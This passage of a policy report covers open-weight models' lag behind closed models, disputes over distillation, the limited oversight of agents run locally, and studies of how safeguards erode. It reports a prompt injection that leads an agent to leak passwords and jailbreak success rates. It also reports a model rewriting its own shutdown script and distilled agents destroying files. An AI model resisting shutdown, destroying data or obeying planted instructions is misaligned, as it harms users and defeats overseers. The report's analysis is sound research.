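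*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or failed to stay on track in a long task.

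The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with Kimi K3, which arrived ten weeks later and rivalled the best closed models on important benchmarks. But Barry's figure is within Amodei's range, and a model can match the best closed models on general benchmarks while remaining behind in a particular field.

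A model seven months behind the best closed models is still capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### What fits on one card

These figures cover open models of any size. In August 2025 Epoch also compared closed models with the best open ones that would fit on a single gaming graphics card. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the distance between the lines. The average lag was 7.4 months on a test of graduate-level science questions, 12.4 months on a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and 6.3 and 7.3 months on two other measures. Epoch thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to specific benchmarks. None of the four measures was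 mainly a test of agents.

That estimate predates Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.5, but later scores fit it fairly well. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3, so a model small enough to fit on the card was at least ten months behind. However, both scores have margins of error several points wide.

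Mozilla's figures suggest that local users lose more capability by running smaller models than by using open ones. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model. The best open model that could run on one server was ten points behind, and the best that could run on one graphics chip was 23 points behind.

Distillation preserves some skills in small models better than others. DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 into several smaller models. The one with 32 billion parameters solved 94.3% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 83.9%. On the graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 62.1% and 33.8%. A small model seems to retain a method of solving problems much better than a large body of knowledge. An agent can make up for some of the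 missing knowledge by looking things up, but planning over many steps is harder to look up, and Lù and Reddy's student stayed furthest behind its teacher on that kind of planning.

### The dispute over what distillation explains

The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. If so, American providers could hold back most of the world's leading open-weight models by protecting their own outputs. Several analysts doubt that distillation matters that much.

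Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, answered Anthropic's February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimated that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so he accepted that this much text could meaningfully improve a model. But he didn't think it was "a crucial factor", because using it well is itself a research problem and training on a teacher model's text sometimes makes the student model worse. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible.

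The volumes have grown since he wrote, and Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek alone is about eighty times the number he dismissed. His judgement on DeepSeek's share may still hold for V4-Pro, which came out before July, but it can't be assumed to hold for later models.

Lambert also argues, independently of volume, that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't generate them. Lambert is right about the attempts, but a closed model can still grade them or help build the tasks. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using a closed model for grading, and Alibaba of something close to using one to build tasks. The student's developer would still have to pay for the computing power. Lambert thinks nobody could fully stop distillation when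 the requests come through so many scattered routes, and that limits on chip sales would have far more effect.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions on Chinese firms that use fraud to extract outputs, but credits much of their progress to their own engineering. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as its own. He thinks stopping the extraction campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He also reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would show that the Chinese models had been trained on text from American models, but not how much that text had improved them.

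The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that "convergence does not establish causation". By its approximate figures, the American lead on Epoch's index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the extraction from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. Chinese developers may have trained on American outputs earlier and on a smaller scale, but if the industrial campaign were the main cause of their progress, it would be odd for the American lead to grow in its first year.

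Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, is the most useful attempt to measure how much distillation helps. Ho asks whether it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On the science questions, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times as much computing power in their main training, and on mathematics they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. Savings this large may be specific to those tests. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation among other improvements, beat comparable open models on a range of benchmarks with a sixth of the training text.

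Ho "weakly" guesses from this that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad set of skills, but probably not tenfold. He adds that the reduction can be much larger for someone who wants only a narrow skill.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

The clearest answer would come from a controlled experiment in which a developer trains the same model twice, with and without the closed model's outputs, and keeps everything else the same, including the computing power. Academics do this with small models, as Lù and Reddy did when they compared their student model before and after training. Only Moonshot could afford to do it for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it has no reason to publish the result. A court or regulator that obtained a company's training records could at least find out how much of the data came from closed models and at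 which stage the company used it.

Timing offers a weaker test that anyone can apply. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Ho assumes that a full training run takes about three months, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained the whole model on Fable 5.1's answers. But it could have used them in the last stage of training, which is much quicker, or trained the model earlier on answers from Fable 5.

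Comparing two companies gives only weak evidence of how much distillation helps. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have accused Amazon of distillation, and its Ergo is about three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi is. But the two companies also differ in their staff, their aims and when they started, among other things, and these differences could also explain the gap.

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protection of hidden reasoning this autumn, which may have accidentally created a better test of how much the accused companies relied on it. If that reasoning was essential, the companies' models should fall further behind over the next year, especially in coding and tool use, the skills on which they collected the most data. If the models keep pace, the companies' own work probably matters more. Saved transcripts or a switch to a less protected provider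 could delay the effect, and changes in chip supply could hide it altogether.

### What stopping distillation could achieve

Suppose the leading labs increase their effective computing power tenfold each year, counting better methods as well as more chips. If distillation triples a follower's effective computing power, losing it would set the follower back log₁₀(3) × 12, or about 5.7 months. If distillation multiplies that power by 1.3, the setback would be about 1.4 months. In both cases the follower falls back once and then continues at the old pace, which is what Fedasiuk means by slowing and not stopping.

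A delay of nearly six months would more than double the lead that closed models had in December 2026. In cybersecurity, it would give defenders nearly six more months to use the best closed models before similar skills became available without provider monitoring. A delay of six weeks might not justify the burden on honest customers.

Protecting closed models' outputs would affect someone building a small agent less directly, because they can use an open model as the teacher where its licence allows. The best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so the protection would delay that person mainly on skills that no open model has yet.

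## What can still be seen when an agent runs on the user's own hardware

Once an agent runs entirely on its user's machine, the provider of the closed model can't see what it does. But an agent often has to sign in to services, open web pages and pay for things, and other companies keep records of these actions. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, calls models on personal computers "invisible to regulators", and an Effective Altruism Forum post written for people in policy is titled *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*. These descriptions are close to true when someone only asks a model questions, but less so when an agent uses outside services.

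### One task in three places

Suppose Ines asks an agent to sort 200 unread emails into folders. One email warns that her printer is low on ink, so she also asks the agent to order a cartridge. The program that runs the agent's loop stays on her laptop, and only the model's location changes.

When an agent runs on a closed model, the developer receives the text of every email the agent opens and every shop page it reads. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a host's servers, the host receives that text instead. If the model runs on the user's own laptop, neither the developer nor a host receives it.

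In all three cases, the mail service has a record of a sign-in and of 200 messages opened within a few minutes. The shop has an order with a delivery address, and the card company has a record of the payment.

| Function | Developer's service | Host's servers | Ines's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Developer does | Host does, at least for billing | Nobody has to |
| Keep a record of the run | Developer usually does, for a limited time | Host could; practice varies | Ines could; some agent programs do it by default |
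| Screen requests for misuse | Developer does | Host could; practice varies | Only Ines could, and she has little reason to |
| Link related users | Developer does | Host could, among its own customers | Nobody can |
| Cut off a user | Developer does | Host could | Nobody can |
| Withdraw or fix the model | Developer does | Host could, for its own customers | Only Ines can, by replacing the file |
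| Count failures and accidents | Developer does, in part | Host could; practice varies | Nobody can |
| Record the sign-in and the purchase | Mail service, shop and card company do | The same companies do | The same companies do |

On a work laptop, her employer could take over several of these functions.

A record on the laptop may be more complete than a provider's. If the police seized the laptop, they might find a year of the agent's work, whereas a provider would often have kept only 30 days. But Ines can delete the record at any time, and even a full record can be hard to interpret. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who asks a local agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to send out the programmer's cloud passwords and delete the project's history. The agent obeys, and because it has all of the programmer's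 permissions, the log contains only ordinary-looking actions.

### Linking users, fixing models and counting accidents

The missing log is the obvious loss. Three others are easier to overlook, because they concern many users at once.

A provider can compare users with each other. If ten people run the same refund fraud with the same downloaded agent, each against a different shop, each shop sees only one odd claim. The card company may notice a pattern in the payments, but it can't see the instructions, which would show that all ten were working from one script. The same problem arises when one user deals with many companies. If the buyer for a Russian recipient had used a local agent, the briefings that revealed the scheme would have stayed private, and each supplier would have seen only a customer asking for prices.

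A provider can also fix a model for everyone in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but each owner has to install it, and some evidence suggests that many don't. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* studied computers that run Ollama, a popular program for local models, and accept requests from the internet. In scans that ran until December 2025, the three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, although Alibaba and Google had published Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 by that summer. People who leave a server open to the internet may be less careful than most about updates. The study also found that 48% of the computers used the same compression format. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in the way such models handle certain text could therefore affect a large share of them at once, and nobody could install a fix on all of them.

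Research has done little to fill this gap. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems and counted 11 about attacks, 12 about defences and only two about running agents in practice. They also found the work on revoking an agent's permissions weak.

The third loss is statistics on how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic could report how rarely Mythos 5.1 misbehaved because the company had counted both the bad outputs and the total outputs. Nobody has either number for a model that people run on their own hardware.

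Suppose a local agent deletes the wrong emails once in every 10,000 tasks, and 50,000 people each give it one task a day, so there are five accidents a day. A provider with logs would have about 35 cases after a week and could look for the cause. An individual user would wait 27 years, on average, to see one, and would probably blame the mail program. Some victims would complain on a forum or report a bug to the makers of the agent program, which may be enough to find the fault. But nobody counts the tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate how often the fault occurs or whether it is less frequent in the next version.

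Sokhansanj has the same difficulty with deliberate misuse. He acknowledges that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that researchers have mostly studied closed models, so he has to extrapolate from closed models when he describes the risks.

### What other companies still record

The first trace is the download. Hugging Face can count a model's downloads and has the network addresses that the requests came from. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download can supply a whole office, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night. Hugging Face also can't tell from a download what anyone did with the model.

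The services that the agent acts on have more information. Ines's mail service can detect that a program has signed in if the agent uses its connection for programs. If the agent works through her normal browser, its activity looks much more like her own, except perhaps for the speed.

Websites recognise some agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) describes how the security company Human Security analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025, a year in which AI-driven traffic nearly tripled. Traffic from agents and browsers with built-in agents grew much faster than traffic from programs that collect web pages in bulk, but was still a tiny part of the total. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to shopping, media and travel, so the shop that sells Ines her cartridge is the sort of business that would notice. These figures cover only the traffic that Human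 Security could identify, and they include agents built on closed models. A shop generally can't tell where the model behind a visitor is running. Agents on home connections are harder to detect because, as SentinelLABS points out, internet services tend to trust home IP addresses as belonging to people.

Her internet provider can see that the laptop connected to the mail service and the shop, as it could if she had done the work by hand.

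These companies see what the agent did but not why. The shop knows that Ines bought a cartridge but not that an email prompted the purchase. Investigators who already suspect someone can request records from several companies and combine them, as they do in cases that don't involve AI. The records are less useful for finding a suspect, which is what a classifier did in the chikungunya case.

Some work leaves no such records and can fairly be called "unmonitorable." The Effective Altruism Forum post on biosecurity gives the example of a person who uses a local model to help plan a biological attack. After the download, that person may have no further contact with any company until they need to buy materials. An agent that writes malicious code and tests it on the same laptop is equally hard to notice until someone uses the code.

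Users may also think a model is local when it is not. Ollama lists models marked "cloud" alongside the downloaded ones but runs them on its own servers, so a user who picks one has a host again. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the network traffic of an Ollama set-up and names three ways information gets out. One is telemetry, the usage data that some client programs send to their makers. The other two involve servers that accept requests from other machines.

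### Work computers

An employer is better placed than anyone else to watch a local agent, since it often owns both the laptop and the network. Netskope, a company that filters its customers' internet traffic, found that 41% of organisations in its data to July 2026 were using Ollama. Netskope says they did so mainly to keep control of their data and spend less on cloud services. An outside company could measure this, which is evidence that running models locally is not completely invisible.

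An earlier report by Netskope, with data from May 2025, explains how an employer can find such programs. When Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp contacts a website, the request includes the program's name. Employers can also look for downloads from Hugging Face. Netskope saw these in 67% of organisations, although on average only 0.3% of the people in each organisation made them. In 5.5% of organisations, Netskope found agents built with the common programming kits and running on the organisation's own machines. That is probably an undercount, because Netskope says on-premises systems are typically the hardest to discover. Some of the agents it did find may have used a closed model over the internet.

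These methods mostly detect someone setting up a model. Once the model file is on the laptop, the exchange between the agent program and the model never crosses the network, as Josh McCarthy of the security company Arms Cyber points out in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026). He adds that the security software already on most work laptops looks for malicious behaviour, and Ollama is a legitimate program. McCarthy recommends software on the device that records which AI programs are running, which files they open and what they do. He has a commercial interest in recommending this, but his reasoning is sound. An employer with such software could even see more than the provider of a closed model does, including files that the agent opened but never sent anywhere.

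Surveys disagree about how many employers have this kind of visibility. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 68% of organisations claim high visibility of their agents, yet 65% had a security incident involving one in the past year. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 536 people in cybersecurity and IT. According to Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), 63% said they could not see where AI was running or what it could reach, up from 56% a year earlier. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* summarises a survey of 600 IT leaders for Cato Networks, in which 61% had found unauthorised AI tools and only 26% had a system to monitor AI use.

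Part of the disagreement may come from who answers. The SANS Institute asked an identically worded question of senior security leaders and practitioners about whether their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk. Half of the leaders said yes, compared with 36% of the practitioners. If leaders are similarly optimistic about what their staff can see, the 68% is too high.

None of these figures separates local agents from those that use a closed model. Employers probably see less of what local agents do, since traffic to OpenAI or Anthropic at least passes through the company's network. Companies that sell security products were partners, sponsors or clients for all three surveys, and they benefit when employers worry about what they can't see.

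### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Its local interface has no login, so if the owner changes one setting to let a second computer use it, anyone on the internet may be able to use it too. This can also happen by accident. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens the connection to other machines, and that Docker routes the traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall.

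Researchers can find these servers by trying many internet addresses and noting which ones answer. SentinelLABS did this with Censys, a company that maps the internet, and they published the results in January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Censys (2026) has since released a broader count. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports an academic scan. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a scan by Mysterium VPN, and Cornelißen reports one by the security company Rapid7.

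| Scan | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Public services built on 15 programs for running language models | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama computers seen at any time in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Censys, July 2026 | Addresses with any of 43 AI tools | over 294,000 |
| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | AI services, 2% of them with a login barrier | 36,769 |
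| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The numbers differ so much because the scans counted different things. SentinelLABS and Censys included every computer that ever answered, and they saw 36% of them only once. Home internet addresses change, so the total may include some machines several times. A steadier group of about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for three-quarters of sightings. In its own count, Censys included many kinds of AI tool besides model servers, and that figure had risen from about 183,000 in October 2025.

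Scans of this kind can't show how many people run models privately, because a correctly configured computer doesn't answer, but they give a rare outside view of what people run. In SentinelLABS's data, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compression formats were 4-bit, so most of the models would fit on one graphics card. At least 201 computers, about one in 900, had a standard set of instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, though SentinelLABS could read the instructions only where the server revealed them.

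SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the computers advertised tool calling, which it treats as a sign that they can run code and reach other systems. This percentage greatly overstates how many run agents, because an agent also needs a program to carry out the model's requests, and a scan can't establish whether a computer has one.

Finding a server doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the computers, depending on the method. About a third ran on machines belonging to the largest cloud companies, which know their customers and can switch the machines off. An internet provider can often match a home connection's address to a subscriber, but outside researchers can't. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn off all the computers.

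Owners often seem unaware of what is happening on their machines. Rapid7 read the lists of models on the servers it found, without sending the models any requests. On 4,209 of the servers, or 55%, the lists contained signs that strangers had accessed them. The most common sign was a marker such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently left to test whether the server would accept commands. Some markers from June were still there in November. On 55 servers, the model names contained coded paths to password files and similar targets, though Rapid7 has no proof that anyone obtained the files.

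A stranger who finds such a server can run an agent on it without creating an account or paying. Owners pay for the electricity and could log every request, but evidently few check the requests.

### What users gain

One gain is privacy, since no AI company receives Ines's 200 emails. Sokhansanj describes hospital researchers who use local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. He also mentions lawyers, whose conversations with clients may lose legal protection if a provider logs them. Activists risk surveillance, since a central service can record every prompt and a state may obtain the record. Any method that let outsiders search local machines for fraudsters would expose these people as well.

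The privacy of running an agent on the user's own hardware depends on setting it up correctly. Rapid7 found models of the kind people use to search document collections on 28% of the open servers in its scan, and suspects that many of them connect to internal company files.

Local users also don't depend on a provider, which can raise its prices, change its terms, refuse whole subjects or discontinue a model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Sokhansanj adds that providers' restrictions are often too broad and block legitimate work in education and political organising.

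This permanence also helps researchers, who can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model if they keep the weights, software and settings. With a closed model, the version used in the original experiment may no longer be available, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed.

Outsiders can also examine an open model in ways a closed one doesn't allow, as Du and colleagues did when they altered their model's internal activity. Independent testers can run the same model file on thousands of invented mailboxes and publish how often it deletes the wrong message. These results would replace some of the missing accident statistics, provided the invented mailboxes are as untidy as real ones.

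## Whether safeguards survive distillation and later changes

A downloaded agent runs without the classifiers that a provider can put around a model it serves. If Ines told the agent on her laptop to write fraudulent emails, only the model's own training could make it refuse. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, it argued, without giving measurements, that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards and that dangerous skills could therefore spread without protection.

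The claim is certainly right about Anthropic's classifiers, which stay with the company. Refusals are a harder case because both the teacher and, usually, the open-weight model chosen as the student have already learned to refuse some requests.

### Refusals that never enter the data

Lù and Reddy's web agent learned from 2,322 successful runs on harmless tasks. Gemini, the teacher model, had little reason to refuse any of these tasks, and a refusal would have counted as a failure and been left out of the training set. A teacher without safeguards could therefore have produced much the same data. If no run contains a request for fraud, the training doesn't reward the student for refusing one.

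In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse prompts containing certain trigger words and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99 to 100% of the triggered prompts. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused at most 3% of them, about the same as before training. Students trained instead to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, although they had never seen an example of the triggered refusal.

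Someone who copies a closed model gets only the text it produces, so the low figures are the ones that apply. They are still indirect evidence, because a planted reaction to a few words is much narrower than safety training, which may affect how a model writes about many subjects.

### How harmless training weakens a student's own refusals

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers commonly train it to refuse harmful requests. Several groups have found that later training on entirely harmless material makes models less likely to refuse such requests.

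In the most relevant study for agents, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on records of harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused 31.7% of the harmful tasks before this fine-tuning and 7.9% afterwards. The share it completed rose from 23.8% to 61.9%.

The completion figures depend on both whether an agent refuses and how capable it is. Qwen2.5 7B refused more often after training (12.7%, up from 3.2%) but also completed more of the harmful tasks (57.1%, up from 14.3%). Before training, it had failed at most of them without refusing. An agent can therefore appear safe because it lacks skill, and distillation removes that protection whether or not the agent refuses more often.

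Hahm and colleagues also found that every one of Llama's refusals on this test started with "I cannot". After training on runs in which the model carries out the task, Llama gave much higher probabilities to opening words that begin the task. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. On some prompts, whether the student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually. Refusal behavior that depends on a few opening words is probably easy to lose.

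The same thing happens without any agent tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled answers to everyday instructions into three small models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports on the OpenThinker models, which started from Qwen2.5 7B and learned to write out their reasoning. The table shows the share of harmful requests or tasks each model complied with. The studies used different tests, so figures can be compared only within a row.

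| Study | Training material | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Harmless web tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Hahm and colleagues | Harmless web tasks | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Everyday instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Everyday instructions | Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| *OpenThoughts* | Written reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5% | 36.8 to 55.5% |

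The size of the damage depends on details a developer might overlook, such as the format of the training examples. The figures from Budathoki and colleagues are for examples formatted as a chat, with the usual markers around each turn. When they trained the Llama student on the same material as plain text, it complied with 29.8% of the harmful requests rather than 39.8%. A Qwen student's compliance rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the chat format and hardly changed with plain text. However, the plain-text students also improved less at following instructions.

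Distillation sometimes weakens safeguards only slightly. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with the models they started from. The distilled models were 1.3 and 4.9 points worse on two measures of refusal in Chinese.

### Putting refusals into the data

A developer who wants a student to refuse can include refusals in the training set. This works less reliably than one might expect.

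*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three open models trained on the answers that OpenAI's closed model o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. The rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

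Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's subtler answers. About a third of the teacher's answers dealt carefully with a sensitive subject instead of refusing outright, and a small student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning to be careful. When they removed these borderline answers, two of the three students ended up safer than before distillation. All of the students also lost some ability in mathematics.

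Other attempts have gone better, mostly when the training data explained why a request was harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 on safety analyses written by different models. Attacks from one standard set succeeded 76.75% of the time when the student learned from its own analyses, 51.25% with a large Qwen model as teacher, and 14.25% with DeepSeek-V3.2. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method based on the student's own safety reasoning cut Qwen3 8B's average rate of harmful responses from 19.6% to 4.5%, with little or no loss of reasoning ability. Training on flat refusals did badly in the same comparison and left a very small Qwen model refusing 83.6% of harmless prompts.

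Refusals can pass from teacher to student if the developer uses suitable examples and takes some care. But someone who distils an agent to get away from a provider's restrictions may not want the refusals to carry over.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

A teacher may also pass on tendencies that are not visible in the text it produces, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called "subliminal learning". They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a student was trained on number sequences from a teacher that had acquired broadly harmful tendencies. Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had been filtered out, but the student still gave harmful answers to about one in ten ordinary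 questions.

The effect appeared when teacher and student had the same base model, and mostly vanished when they didn't. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change Δ turns that model into the teacher. If the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that narrows this difference moves the student's weights by

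step = c × JᵀJΔ

where c is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = c × |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the training examples are about, then, the step never takes the student against the direction in which the teacher moved, and it usually takes the student some way along it. If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer JΔ and the argument fails. (It also covers only one small step, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs.)

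Nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's base weights, so by this account a Qwen model distilled from Claude should not pick up Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. Two 2026 studies suggest that the condition is less strict in practice.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things. They had it plan safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion in any form. They then trained a student with the same base model on the remaining plans. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from the format of the training data, since a student of a similar but harmless teacher reached 6.9%. The student's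 rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

When the tools worked and the agent could look around first, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for the student of the harmless teacher. The student still mostly obeyed an explicit ban on deletion. The effect was weaker with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, which don't share a base model. The Qwen model chose destruction 16.2% of the time before training and 25.5% after, and the rate fell in one of the three training runs.

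In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a clearer effect across model families. They made two versions of one Qwen model, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one more careful to avoid it. Both answered the same science questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. Much of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". However, the students' refusals of plainly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, and a second pair of teachers had much less influence.

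If this holds more widely, a careful teacher might pass on some of its caution through text that contains no refusals, which would count slightly against Anthropic's claim. The teachers in both studies had been deliberately pushed to extremes, so ordinary differences between commercial models may have smaller effects. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) used commercial models as teachers and found that, after learning from the same harmless tasks, students of Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked confidential information slightly more often than students of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on such harmless runs also raised the overall rate of leaking from 4.6% to 15.5%.

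Dang and colleagues had another model inspect the filtered training data for signs of deletion. That model removed one of the 1,200 examples, and the student still learned the tendency to delete. People who build local agents therefore have a practical reason to test what the student does in ambiguous situations.

### Measurements of Chinese models

Several of the companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation publish their weights, so independent testers can examine the results.

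In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The most resistant, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), testers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's later V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts in every subject they tried.

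CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose, even under public jailbreaks, and that none of 31 public methods for hijacking agents worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

It was far more compliant as an agent. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, each with up to 300 rounds, and it never refused. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten tries. These tasks are less clearly harmful than the questions, since security staff do the same work to find flaws before criminals do, but someone with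 bad intentions can describe the job in the same neutral way.

CAISI tested the safeguards of the closed American models with their providers' classifiers switched on, and the Chinese models without any. This fairly reflects what each kind of user gets, but we can learn little from it about how the refusals in the weights compare. A test by Concordia AI gives some idea of how much a provider's guardrails add. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them, as a local user would run it.

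These results fit only part of Anthropic's claim. The US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.AI, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks far better than the DeepSeek models. The difference seems more likely to come from how much safety training each company adds than from distillation itself. The student models in the academic studies also lost refusals, though nothing about those experiments was illicit. Whether the teacher model's owner consented does not affect what the student learns, but a company that hides the source of its data may also be less careful about safety.

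A direct test would compare one of the accused companies' models before and after it trained on Claude's outputs, and only the company could run it. Chinese developers publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine of these developers and found safety results for 31. The companies may have run other tests privately.

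### Removing refusals after release

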